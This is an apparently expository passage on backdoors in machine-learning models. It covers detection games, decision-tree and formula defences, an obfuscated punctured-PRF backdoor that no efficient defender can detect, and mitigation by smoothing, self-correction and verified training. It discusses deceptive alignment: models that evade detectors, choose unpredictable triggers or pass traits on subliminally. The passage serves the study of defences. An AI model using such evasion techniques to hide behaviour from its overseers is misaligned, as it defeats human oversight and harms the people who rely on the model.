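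Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that needs no training. The defender draws a random function h from the class and flags x′ if h and the suspect function label it differently. The draw favours functions close to the suspect one, with weights proportional to e^(−m × distance), where distance is the fraction of D on which the two functions disagree. Replacing f with f* changes the weight of any h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), or about 1.5 with the figures above. An h drawn from around f* therefore predicts f almost as well as one drawn from around f. The guarantee is only a logarithmic factor weaker than the one for voting. The defender can also check whether the method suits the suspect function by measuring how often h disagrees with it on ordinary inputs.

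### A defender with limited time

The prediction method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time. A class is *efficiently defendable* if some detection method runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ and wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below one over some polynomial in n and 1/δ. The definition needs this limit on ε because, by Theorem 4.1, even a defender with unlimited time fails when ε is too large.

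If a class can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently. A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from labelled examples, for any D, to any chosen accuracy and confidence. The defender can use this algorithm in place of the slow one and take a majority vote as before. For a failure chance of 1 per cent, the proof uses a target error rate of 1 in 1,200 for the learner and 922 votes.

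The converse is false, at least in a model of computation where every program can read the same huge table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2ⁿ functions that each take their labels from a different part of the table. Nobody can learn such a function efficiently, because each label is an independent random bit. But any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so when ε is small the attacker has no allowed choice of f*, and the defender can accept every input.

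The defender's success here means little, so a second version allows each function to have one exceptional input with its own label. The attacker can now always plant a backdoor by making x* the exception. The functions are still impossible to learn efficiently, but each function's description includes any exceptional input, so the defender only has to check whether that input is x′.

Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar class exists without the random table, and they regard finding a natural example as a central open problem. Their candidate is the class of shallow circuits, which nobody can learn efficiently if a certain problem about cube roots is hard. They prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

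These results allow the attacker to choose any function in the class. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of training data. If the attack succeeds, the trained network responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule that defines a trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well, so an attacker cannot use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

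Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models recognised triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85 to 93 per cent. In the other version, the rule depended on a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. Both the attackers' and the defenders' models then scored 48 to 51 per cent, no better than chance.

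The defender in this argument already has a representative set of correctly labelled triggers. A bank that had caught thousands of altered applications might have such a set. The developers of a model that responds to a cue nobody has yet produced would have no triggers to learn from. This is why the defender in the game gets only a single input.

### Reading the path through a decision tree

Christiano and colleagues found a defence that requires no learning for one natural class, decision trees. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time and goes left or right depending on the bit's value, until it reaches a leaf that holds the label. A leaf reached after testing k different bits has depth k, and if inputs are uniformly random, it receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them.

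Suppose every tree in the class has at most s leaves. The defender follows x′ to its leaf and flags it if

2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s.

A clean tree causes a false alarm on at most a fraction δ of the inputs, because it has at most s leaves and each leaf that would raise a false alarm receives at most a fraction δ/s of the inputs.

A backdoor, however, needs a deep leaf. Suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth j in f and one at depth k in f*. Any input that matches x* on all the bits tested along the two paths reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* disagree on it as well. There are at most j + k such bits, so the two trees disagree on at least 2^−(j+k) of all inputs. The rules limit this fraction to ε. Because x* is drawn at random after the attacker has fixed f, it almost certainly reaches a fairly shallow leaf of f, so its leaf in f* must be deep.

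With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1 per cent, the defender flags any input that reaches a depth of 17 or more. The proof requires ε to be below δ²/s², which is 10⁻¹⁰ here, so j + k must be at least 34. If x* reaches depth 10 in the clean tree, it must reach at least depth 24 in the backdoored one, so the defender flags it.

The check takes about as long as running the tree once. Known methods for learning such trees efficiently have to run them many times, on inputs the learner chooses. Christiano and colleagues call the tree defence *mechanistic* because it uses how the tree reached its label and never runs the tree on any other input.

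An estimator can sum the same quantity, 2⁻ᵏ, over the leaves that hold a catastrophic label to get the exact failure probability on uniform inputs. A catastrophic leaf at depth 24 adds about 6 × 10⁻⁸, whether or not any test input reaches it. For decision trees, an estimator can therefore achieve the relative accuracy that white-box undetectable backdoors rule out for other networks. Both the defence and the sum require independent input bits, and the fields of a loan application are not independent.

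A mechanistic defence is harder to find for Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with AND and OR gates. One idea is to flag any input that gives some gate a combination of values that is rare for random inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoor that defeats this defence. The clean formula is xₙ AND xₙ₋₁. The backdoored one also outputs 1 when the first n − 1 bits are all 1, so the two differ only on the input 11…10. If this addition were written plainly as an AND of n − 1 bits, it would almost never output 1 on a random input, so the defence would flag the trigger.

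Read's version hides the large AND in a chain of small steps. It starts with x₁. For each k from 2 to n − 1, it takes the OR of the current value and (xₙ AND xₖ), then the AND of that result and xₖ. The final output is the same as before, but each gate now receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no single gate does anything unusual on the trigger.

The chain would also make a simple estimator inaccurate. The true probability that the formula outputs 1 is 1/4 + 2⁻ⁿ, where the 2⁻ⁿ comes from the backdoor. An estimator that treated the two inputs of each gate as independent would give about 0.20 for a long chain, an error of about 0.05, which is far larger than the backdoor's contribution. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a successful defence might start by rewriting the formula in a simpler form.

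### A cue that chance did not choose

In the Alignment Research Center's analogy with deceptive alignment, f is the well-behaved model and f* the deceptive one. Training tends to remove frequent misbehaviour, so if developers use training sets in proportion to the number of parameters, the two models should not disagree on much more than 1/d of training inputs. The center concludes that ε is probably small compared with 1/d, and that detection is therefore possible in principle.

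The theorem needs more than this, because its upper bound of 15dε improves on guessing only when ε is below 1/(30d). In the worked example, ε was 1/(1000d). A model that responds to a cue that never occurs in training would easily meet the condition on ε, but it might not if it sometimes misclassifies a training input as the cue.

The more serious difficulty, as the center acknowledges, is that a deceptive model's trigger is not random. The proof relies on x* being drawn from D independently of f, so a learner that predicts f well on random inputs will probably predict it well at x* too. A deceptive model might instead pick the inputs on which a newly trained model is least predictable.

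Training a new model may also reproduce the fault. The center worries that ordinary training might favour deception, perhaps because planning towards a goal is a more general strategy than the alternatives, and the defender's new models would come from a similar process. If most of the 2,800 voters were deceptive in the same way, they would agree with the suspect model on its trigger, and the defender would accept it. Fresh samples do not help, because all the voters share the training method that causes the error.

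Some evidence also suggests that a new model can pick up a trait from training data that shows no sign of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes this effect, called subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. In one set-up, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. When they fine-tune a "student" model on these sequences, the student can acquire the same preference. The effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same base model, but it can also occur between models with different bases if the queries cover a wide range of subjects.

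This cannot happen in the formal game, where each label is a single bit and a sample that avoids every input where f and f* disagree is identical to one from f. But language models produce whole texts, and a deceptive model's texts could differ slightly from a well-behaved model's on many ordinary inputs. The center suggests reading a model's output one bit at a time and ignoring unimportant differences such as phrasing. A defender who trained new models on the full texts would lose this protection.

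Christiano and colleagues expect mechanistic defences to do better. A deceptive model needs some internal process for determining that it is no longer in training, and this process should be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs. A detector for this process would not depend on how the trigger was chosen or require training another model. But they have few examples of such defences besides the one for decision trees.

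Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested similar detectors on language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some detectors worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks they tried. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that nobody has yet turned the idea behind such detectors into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the center has mostly set the idea aside while it works on estimation.

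## One altered input inside an obfuscated circuit

Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits. Their theorem also applies to mechanistic defences, and it covers neural networks because they can compute any such circuit. In the attack used in the proof, the original and backdoored circuits differ on a single input. A defender who has that input and can read every gate still wins the runtime detection game barely more often than by guessing.

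### A random-looking function with one value missing

The attack starts from a *pseudorandom function*, which assigns a label, 0 or 1, to each n-bit input. Anyone who has the function's secret key K can compute these labels quickly. To an efficient observer without K, the labels look like independent coin tosses, even if the observer chooses the inputs.

In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a way to build such functions from a pseudorandom generator that stretches one seed into two, a left one and a right one. The function starts with K as the seed. For each bit of the input, it applies the generator to the current seed and keeps the left seed for a 0 or the right seed for a 1. For the input 101, it keeps the right seed, then the left, then the right. The first bit of the final seed is the label.

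Cryptographers later noticed that they could *puncture* such a key, replacing it with a key that works on every input except one. Puncturing K at 101 means discarding K and keeping the three seeds that branch off the path: the left seed from the first step, the right seed from the second and the left seed from the third. These give the labels of the four inputs that begin with 0, the two that begin with 11, and the input 100. Only the label of 101 is missing, and it still looks like a coin toss to anyone who has just the three seeds. With 128-bit inputs and seeds, a punctured key is 128 seeds, or two kilobytes.

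### What obfuscation guarantees

The attack also relies on indistinguishability obfuscation. As before, security requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, their obfuscated forms are indistinguishable. Circuits of different sizes can be made equal by adding gates that do nothing to the smaller one. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) also requires the obfuscated circuit to be at most polynomially larger than the original.

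For example, (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃) always gives the same answer as x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃). The first formula has three gates and the second has two, so the second needs one idle gate to match the first in size. After obfuscation, no efficient test can determine which formula the programmer wrote.

An obfuscator can easily meet the security condition if size doesn't matter. It could write out the function's output on every input, and the table would be identical for both formulas. But a table for 128-bit inputs has about 3 × 10³⁸ entries, so the difficulty is hiding the original circuit while keeping the new one small.

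### The attack

The attacker picks a random key K and lets D be the uniform distribution over all n-bit inputs. The circuit C_K computes the pseudorandom function with key K, and the original function f is an obfuscated copy of C_K.

The trigger x* is then drawn at random. The attacker punctures K at x* and writes a program that compares its input with x*. On any other input, the program uses the punctured key to compute the usual label. On x*, it returns a stored bit, the opposite of C_K's label. The obfuscated form of this program is the backdoored function f*.

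The proof also uses a circuit f̃ that the attacker never builds. It is the same as f*, except that its stored bit is the correct label.

| Circuit, before obfuscation | Key it contains | Label on x* |
|---|---|---|
| f | K | C_K(x*) |
| f̃ | K punctured at x* | C_K(x*), stored |
| f* | K punctured at x* | 1 − C_K(x*), stored |

The attacker pads C_K with idle gates before obfuscating it, so that all three circuits in the table start out the same size.

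### Why the defender cannot tell the circuits apart

The defender receives either f with a random input x or f* with the trigger x*. The proof turns the first case into the second through a series of small changes, none of which an efficient defender can notice.

Replacing x with x* in the pair (f, x) does not change the pair's distribution, because x* is also uniformly random and independent of f.

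The next step replaces f with f̃. The two circuits contain different keys, but they give the same label on every input, including x*, so obfuscation hides the replacement. Knowing x* doesn't help the defender, because the security condition holds even for a test that is given the inputs the circuits treat specially.

The last change flips the stored bit, which turns f̃ into f*. These two circuits compute different functions, so the security condition no longer applies, and the proof relies on the punctured key instead. Suppose a defender rejects 50 per cent of the pairs that contain f̃ and 60 per cent of those that contain f*. Someone who has x*, the punctured key and a bit that is either the true label or a coin toss could store that bit in the program, obfuscate the program and give it to the defender. The defender would reject 50 per cent of the time if the bit is the true label, and 55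 per cent of the time if it is a coin toss, because the circuit is then equally likely to be f̃ or f*. The defender's answers would therefore help to distinguish the missing label from a coin toss, which puncturing makes infeasible.

Let a be the largest advantage that an efficient test can gain against the obfuscation, and b the largest it can gain against the punctured key. The defender's chance of winning is then at most

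1/2 + a/2 + b.

Both a and b are negligible. If each were 2⁻⁸⁰, for example, the defender would beat guessing by about 10⁻²⁴.

The attack needs both obfuscation and puncturing. Obfuscation keeps the defender from reading x* in the comparison. Without puncturing, the circuit would contain K, and the proof could not justify treating the stored bit as random.

In the RSA-2048 example, the misbehaviour stayed hidden because nobody could run the program on the prime factor. Here the defender can run the circuit on x*, but every run returns the same bit, and the defender has nothing to compare it with. The voting defence doesn't help, because a learner that has seen the labels of other inputs can only guess the label of x*.

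### How well founded the assumptions are

The theorem assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Obfuscation is by far the stronger assumption. Researchers proposed the first candidate obfuscators in 2013, and others broke many of them over the next few years. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020), many computer scientists came to doubt that secure obfuscation was possible.

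The position changed when Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built an obfuscator for all polynomial-size circuits from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied:

- a Diffie–Hellman-type problem is hard in certain groups built from elliptic curves;
- Learning With Errors (LWE) is hard, which means that nobody can efficiently solve linear equations modulo a prime when every equation has a small error;
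- a related problem, in which most equations are exact and a small share have random errors, is also hard;
- there is a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.

All four assumptions must hold even against attackers whose running time grows faster than any polynomial, which is a stronger requirement than usual. Yuval Ishai, a cryptographer at the Technion who was not an author, told Quanta Magazine that "barring a really surprising development, these assumptions will stand".

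A large quantum computer would be such a development, because it could solve the elliptic-curve problem. Cini and colleagues note that this line of constructions is not secure against quantum attack. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, the main open question in the area is whether any obfuscator is. They add that every candidate based only on lattices uses new assumptions, many of which are known to be false. *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE* presents attacks on one popular family of these assumptions, evasive LWE.

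Obfuscating only pseudorandom functions, roughly the kind of function this backdoor uses, would not be much easier than obfuscating all circuits. Branco and colleagues prove that, if LWE is hard enough, a sufficiently secure obfuscator for pseudorandom functions with random keys could be used to build one for all circuits.

Ordinary LWE looks more secure than these newer variants. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The obfuscator of Jain and colleagues uses unstructured LWE, but with less noise than ordinary encryption needs, so it relies on a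 somewhat stronger assumption.

The backdoor may not need obfuscation. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a *private* puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured key also hides which input is missing, might be enough. Cryptographers have built such functions from LWE. If the suggestion is right, a similar theorem would rest on much weaker assumptions and might hold against defenders with quantum computers.

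### The cost of building one

Nobody can yet obfuscate a circuit of useful size. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, who are trying to make obfuscation practical, say in a 2026 revision of *Diamond iO* (2025) that it "remains far from practical". *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a Zero Knowledge newsletter about an interview with their team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. By comparison, a table with a one-bit output for each of the 16 possible inputs would take up two bytes.

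Even those figures come from an incomplete system. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (2025), Suegami said that the code encrypted only a key rather than a whole circuit, that its first pseudorandom function could not be proven secure, and that its parameters might be too optimistic.

Much of the computing time in earlier designs came from a slow encryption step that the user had to repeat for every input bit. Suegami and colleagues replace this step with matrix multiplication, which they estimate is at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. Most of the remaining computing time goes to decryption, which their method does not remove. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group behind this work, set a target of 64 input bits in the 2026 roadmap on its project page, *Machina iO*, and described that as the first practical obfuscation beyond the scale of a lookup table.

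Even 64-bit inputs would be too short for this attack. In the proof, K is as long as the input, so a well-funded defender might be able to try all 2⁶⁴ keys. A secure version would need inputs of around 128 bits or more, as well as a circuit large enough to do something useful.

### The effect on the failure probability

The altered circuit gives the original label on all but one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. If D is uniform and the catastrophe detector's verdict changes on x*, then

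|P[f* fails] − P[f fails]| = 2⁻ⁿ

exactly. If the verdict on x* doesn't change, the difference is zero. For n = 128, the difference is as small as the bound for a checksum with 128 secret bits. This calculation needs no cryptographic assumption and holds for any detector, including one that contains the attacker's key.

Suppose the detector counts the label 1 as a failure. About half the labels of a pseudorandom function are 1, so an estimator could return 1/2 for both circuits without examining either. If the function behaves like a random table, the typical error is about 2⁻⁶⁵, or 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The random choice of K, rather than the backdoor, causes almost all of this error.

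Knowing the exact failure probability would not help the defender either. The number of inputs labelled 1 typically varies by about 9 × 10¹⁸ from one key to another, and the backdoor changes it by one. No threshold therefore separates the clean circuits from the altered ones, and the objection to estimators doesn't apply because it depends on such a threshold. An estimator can be extremely accurate on both circuits while the defender can still only guess about the input it is given.

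The random labels are essential to the attack. If f almost never output 1, the defender could flag every 1 and would nearly always be right. The same defence works for a model that rarely produces catastrophic outputs, as long as the defender has enough compute to run the catastrophe detector on every output. The attack is a threat when a wrong output looks like an ordinary one. For example, a bank that sees a loan approval may have no quick way to tell that the honest classifier would have refused the loan.

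As with the earlier backdoors, the failure is still certain for the applicant whose form is x*.

### Whether trained networks are obfuscated

The Alignment Research Center doubts, with good reason, that ordinary training would produce anything this precise. No efficient method can learn a pseudorandom function from labelled examples, so training cannot arrive at the attacker's f by fitting data. An obfuscated circuit is also vastly larger than the original, and ordinary training objectives don't reward a network for using its weights this way.

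The center still takes the theorem as a warning, because a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense. It might follow one general rule in almost every situation but break it in a few, with the exception spread across so many weights that nobody can isolate it.

The center's evidence is that researchers still cannot read most trained networks. This is weaker than a proof of obfuscation because it shows only that present methods fail, and a better technique could make those networks readable. The theorem rules out every efficient method of reading a securely obfuscated circuit. An automated estimator or detector also doesn't need an explanation that a person can follow.

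But a backdoor doesn't need cryptography to evade today's detectors. Read's formula defeats one plausible mechanistic defence with a chain of simple gates, and the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested on language models were unreliable across tasks. The theorem rules out an efficient runtime defence with a guarantee for arbitrary weights, but it doesn't settle how hard trained networks are to interpret, which is therefore an empirical question.

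### A defender who has the key

The attack fails if the defender has the original key K, because the defender can compute C_K(x′) for the input x′ it receives and compare the result with the circuit's label. The labels agree if the circuit is f and differ if it is f* and x′ is the trigger, so the defender always wins. The defender doesn't have to read the obfuscated circuit or know x* in advance.

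A defender with unlimited time could find K by labelling about 300 random inputs with the suspect circuit and trying every key until one reproduced all the labels. With 128-bit keys, that could take 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The circuit therefore contains the information needed to recognise the trigger, but an efficient defender cannot extract it.

Christiano and colleagues see a parallel between a defender who has K and developers who can watch a deceptive model being trained. But K gives the defender a clean copy of the function to compare against, which a record of training does not necessarily provide.

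## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that cannot tell whether its network has a backdoor can still treat every network as if it had one. The researcher Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, compares this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. The proofs of undetectability rule out telling clean and backdoored networks apart, but a procedure that treats both the same way doesn't need to do that.

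### Averaging over noisy copies

Goldwasser and colleagues end their 2022 paper with one such procedure, called *randomised smoothing*. The bank makes several copies of the application x and adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to each entry. It then runs the network on each noisy copy and uses the average score in place of the network's score on x itself.

Suppose a trigger x′ lies at distance d from x. If d is much smaller than σ, the noisy copies of x and those of x′ have almost the same distribution, so their average scores must be close. For scores between −1 and 1, the averages differ by at most about 0.8d/σ. This holds for any network, even one built maliciously.

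Accuracy does require assumptions about the task, though not about the network. The correct answer must change little over distances of about σ, and noisy copies of ordinary applications must still look fairly ordinary, because a network that is accurate on D may be inaccurate on inputs unlike those in D. The bank can check whether the smoothed network is still accurate by testing it on held-out cases.

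For networks that output labels, the bank takes a majority vote. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, give a guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If a share p of noisy copies receives the winning label, that label stays the same for every input within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 99 per cent, R is 2.3σ, and with p = 60 per cent it is only 0.25σ. To protect against larger triggers the bank has to increase σ, but more noise also pushes p towards 50 per cent.

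For the backdoor in random Fourier features, adding noise makes the bank's classifier useless long before the noise is large enough to hide the key. The key has length 20 when inputs have a million entries. Noise with σ = 0.001 has a total length of only about 1, yet it shrinks the average output of each cosine unit by a factor of about 400 million. The votes then split almost evenly, whether or not the network has a backdoor.

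The signature backdoor looks like an easier target. If noise flips 1 per cent of the bits, a 512-bit signature survives intact in only about 0.6 per cent of the copies, and the original network determines the output for the rest. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker could use error-correcting codes to make a modified signature backdoor survive any noise that is small compared with the change the trigger makes. The bank could respond with more noise and the attacker with a larger trigger, until either the trigger becomes conspicuous or the network becomes useless.

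An attacker targeting one particular application can avoid this contest. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) describes a supplier who corrupts the network's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input x\*. The neighbourhood is so improbable under D that the network's measured accuracy hardly changes. The network then gives the wrong answer on every noisy copy of x\*, and smoothing certifies that answer as stable.

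### Asking about other inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by never querying the network near x\*. Their procedures, called mitigators, can run the suspect network and may draw correctly labelled examples from D. A *global* mitigator produces a complete clean network. A *local* mitigator takes one input and produces a clean answer for that input only, which can be much more efficient.

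The defender defines "clean" by fixing an ideal distribution of networks, such as the output of honest training, that depends on the task but not on the supplier. A global mitigator is secure if its output has almost exactly this distribution for every sufficiently accurate network it might receive. The bank therefore ends up with practically the same result whether its supplier is honest or dishonest. A local mitigator that outputs a number must give an answer within some margin δ of the ideal one on every input, except with negligible probability.

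The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function h, and that arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. For any u,

h(x\*) = h(x\* + u) − h(u).

The mitigator draws u uniformly at random, runs the network on x\* + u and on u, and subtracts the second output from the first. For example, let h(x) = 3x modulo 101. The correct answer at x\* = 20 is 60, but the supplier has made the network return 7 there. If u is 90, then x\* + u wraps around to 9. The network correctly returns 27 for 9 and 68 for 90. Subtracting gives 27 − 68 = −41, which is 60 modulo 101.

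Because of the wrap-around, x\* + u is uniformly random whatever x\* is, so a query lands on the trigger only by chance. If the network is wrong on 1 per cent of all inputs, both answers in a pair are right at least 98 per cent of the time. With 21 independent pairs and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong final answer is below one in ten trillion. This holds for any x\* the attacker chooses before the mitigator draws its random numbers.

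Here the attacker chooses the trigger, which had to be random in the runtime detection game of Christiano and colleagues. The attacker does not choose the distribution or the correct answers.

### Why real-valued inputs need a different shift

Ages and sums of money don't wrap around. Suppose an application has 100 entries between 0 and 1, D is uniform over this box, and every entry of x\* is 1/2. The mitigator could try to split x\* into u, drawn from D, and x\* − u, but the second point lies inside the box with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Outside the box, a network can return anything and still be accurate.

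Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead choose two points on a line through x\*, each uniformly distributed over the allowed inputs. A linear function changes at a constant rate along any line, so its values at the two points determine its value at x\*.

The second point must be chosen carefully. Suppose the allowed inputs form a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1 centred at x\*. Picking a point uniformly along a radius would put it within distance 1/2 of x\* half the time, although this region holds only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the ball's volume. An attacker could corrupt the whole region without visibly reducing accuracy and spoil half of these queries. The correct density at distance r from the centre is 100r⁹⁹, which puts almost every query near the surface.

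Small errors grow because both points are far from x\* and close to each other. Suppose the correct values are £598 at distance 0.98 and £599 at distance 0.99. The line through them gives £500 at x\*. If the network instead returns £598.50 for the first point, the line gives £549.50, so a 50 pence error becomes an error of almost £50. The mitigator repeats the procedure and takes the median, which discards extreme answers but doesn't remove small errors that the supplier has spread over many inputs.

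The theorem allows for this by requiring the network's answers to be within δ/(20n) of the correct ones on most inputs, where n is the number of entries and δ is the final margin. For 100 entries and a final margin of £1,000, that means within 50 pence. An attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the final margin. A refined version estimates the attacker's systematic bias from a few correctly labelled examples and subtracts it, which makes the answers right on average. It also reduces the growth in errors from a factor of about n to about n^(9/10), but it requires the noise in the true labels to be benign.

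### Which tasks have enough structure

The same idea works for polynomials. Along any line, a polynomial of degree k in n variables becomes a polynomial in one variable of degree at most k, so k + 1 points determine it. In modular arithmetic, Alam and Saalmann show that one such line gives the exact answer with probability at least 2/3 if the network is wrong on at most 1/(3(k + 1)) of inputs. With real numbers, errors can grow by a factor of (nk²)^k, ignoring constants. For a polynomial of degree 3 in 1,000 variables, this factor is about 7 × 10¹¹, and few trained networks could be precise enough to offset it.

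The global mitigator covers a different class, the *Fourier-heavy* functions of n bits. Any function of n bits can be written as a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether a certain group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The function is Fourier-heavy if each weight is either zero or at least some threshold τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees are Fourier-heavy, and so are functions that depend on only a few bits.

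The mitigator queries the suspect network, using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, to find which parities have large weights. It then discards the network and estimates the weights from correctly labelled examples. A supplier who flips the label of one 128-bit input changes each weight by only 2⁻¹²⁷, too little to affect the list of parities. The supplier could change the list only by making the network noticeably inaccurate.

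For decision trees of depth 7 on 128 bits, the guarantee holds only if the network is wrong on at most about one input in 590,000. But the mitigator runs in polynomial time when tree depth grows in proportion to log n, whereas the best-known general method for learning such functions from random examples takes more than polynomial time.

| Correct answers are close to | Type of mitigation | What the bank needs besides the network |
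|---|---|---|
| a linear function | local | nothing, or a few labelled examples for the refined version |
| a polynomial of low degree | local | nothing |
| a Fourier-heavy function | global | labelled examples |

All three results assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, over a bounded convex set in the first two cases and over all bit strings in the third. Loan applications are not distributed this way. The bank can verify the network's accuracy with a modest test set, but it usually has to assume that the task has the structure the guarantee requires.

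Some such assumption is unavoidable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the correct labels are completely random, a mitigator can do little better than build a table of the labels it has seen. It could have built such a table about as easily from ordinary labelled examples, so cleaning the network is no easier than training a new one. Much the same is true for the pseudorandom labels in the previous section's attack.

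Even when a mitigator works, it can save little compared with training a new model. Learning a linear function of 100 entries from scratch takes a few hundred labelled loans, which any bank has.

### Random numbers the supplier cannot choose

The bank could also try to prevent the backdoor. The Fourier backdoor depends entirely on tampered random numbers, so it fails if the company cannot choose those numbers. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three ways to ensure this. The bank can supply the numbers, the company can prove that it drew them honestly, or several servers can generate them jointly.

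Joint generation works even if the parties distrust each other. The company picks a random string and sends the bank a cryptographic commitment, which hides the string but prevents the company from changing it later. The bank then announces its own string, and the company reveals the one it committed to. They combine the strings bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. The result is random if either party chose honestly, because neither knew the other's string when it fixed its own. With more servers, one honest server is enough.

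The company also has to prove that it used these numbers. It can attach a succinct cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, and the bank can check this much faster than it could repeat the training. If the bank's data are private, the two can train the network through secure two-party computation, in which neither sees the other's inputs. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than training alone, and Alam and Saalmann say these methods need further practical work before they can handle models of today's size.

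More fundamentally, the proof covers only the agreed training procedure. It suits a bank that knows how to train the network and is just renting computers, but a bank that hires the company for its expertise has no procedure of its own to specify. The company could design an architecture that includes a signature check, describe the check as preprocessing, and give a valid proof that it trained exactly this architecture with fair random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case to future work.

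False training data would also pass verification. But by Kaneko's argument, a company that can only falsify labels is limited to trigger rules that are easy enough to learn. The cryptographic backdoors Kaneko discusses enter through the random numbers or the weights, which verified training protects. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not removing the behaviour, and it doesn't cover a company that also tailors the training inputs to its secret.

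### Correcting an input without recognising it

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) considers a defender who trains the network honestly and an attacker who then submits inputs designed to make it fail. The defender can either flag the bad inputs (detection) or answer them correctly (mitigation). Gluch and Goldwasser prove that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification but not for generative tasks, where one input can have many correct answers.

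A defender who can compute the correct label independently can detect an error by comparing that label with the network's. If there are many correct answers, a difference does not prove an error, because both answers may be correct.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) extends this work with a task built on a long computation whose steps must happen in order. Each input is a certified record of the computation after some number of steps, ℓ, and a correct answer is any record at least √ℓ steps further on. Half of the inputs are encrypted, which hides the value of ℓ.

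The attacker starts with an early record and feeds the network's answers back to it. A network whose training took S steps cannot continue correctly much beyond step S, so it fails after roughly √S rounds. The records are encrypted, but the attacker has the decryption key and can see where the failure occurs. It then submits the record on which the network failed, which looks to the defender like any other encrypted input.

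A defender who can compute after seeing the input doesn't need to recognise it as an attack. The defender advances the record by about √S steps and returns the result, using a form of encryption that allows calculation on encrypted data. If training took 10¹² steps, this takes about a million, ignoring polynomial factors. Under the paper's cryptographic assumptions, no fixed network trained on a comparable budget can withstand the attack, even with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs.

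Gluch and colleagues' theorem shows that a defender can sometimes give a correct answer even when it can't give a warning. It doesn't show that anyone can remove a planted backdoor from a generative model, because, as they stress, their defender trains its own network. The engineering assistant's task is also generative. If its developers had a slow but trustworthy way to produce a plan, they could use that plan, even though comparing it with the assistant's might not reveal sabotage, since good plans differ.

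### Estimating the failures of a cleaned network

A local mitigator gives an estimator something that the suspect network cannot, a bound that holds for every input. In the wrap-around example, 69 pairs of queries are enough to bring the chance of a wrong answer below 2⁻¹²⁸ at any x\*. For any distribution D′, therefore,

P[cleaned answer is a catastrophe] ≤ P[correct answer is a catastrophe] + 2⁻¹²⁸,

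with x drawn from D′ on both sides. D′ can be the key-holder's own distribution, on which a network with a signature backdoor fails every time. It can even be one that nobody can sample yet, like the factors of RSA-2048. The limits on how much an undetectable backdoor can add to the failure rate covered neither case. For real-valued inputs the bound is slightly weaker, because the first term on the right has to include correct answers that lie within δ of a catastrophic one.

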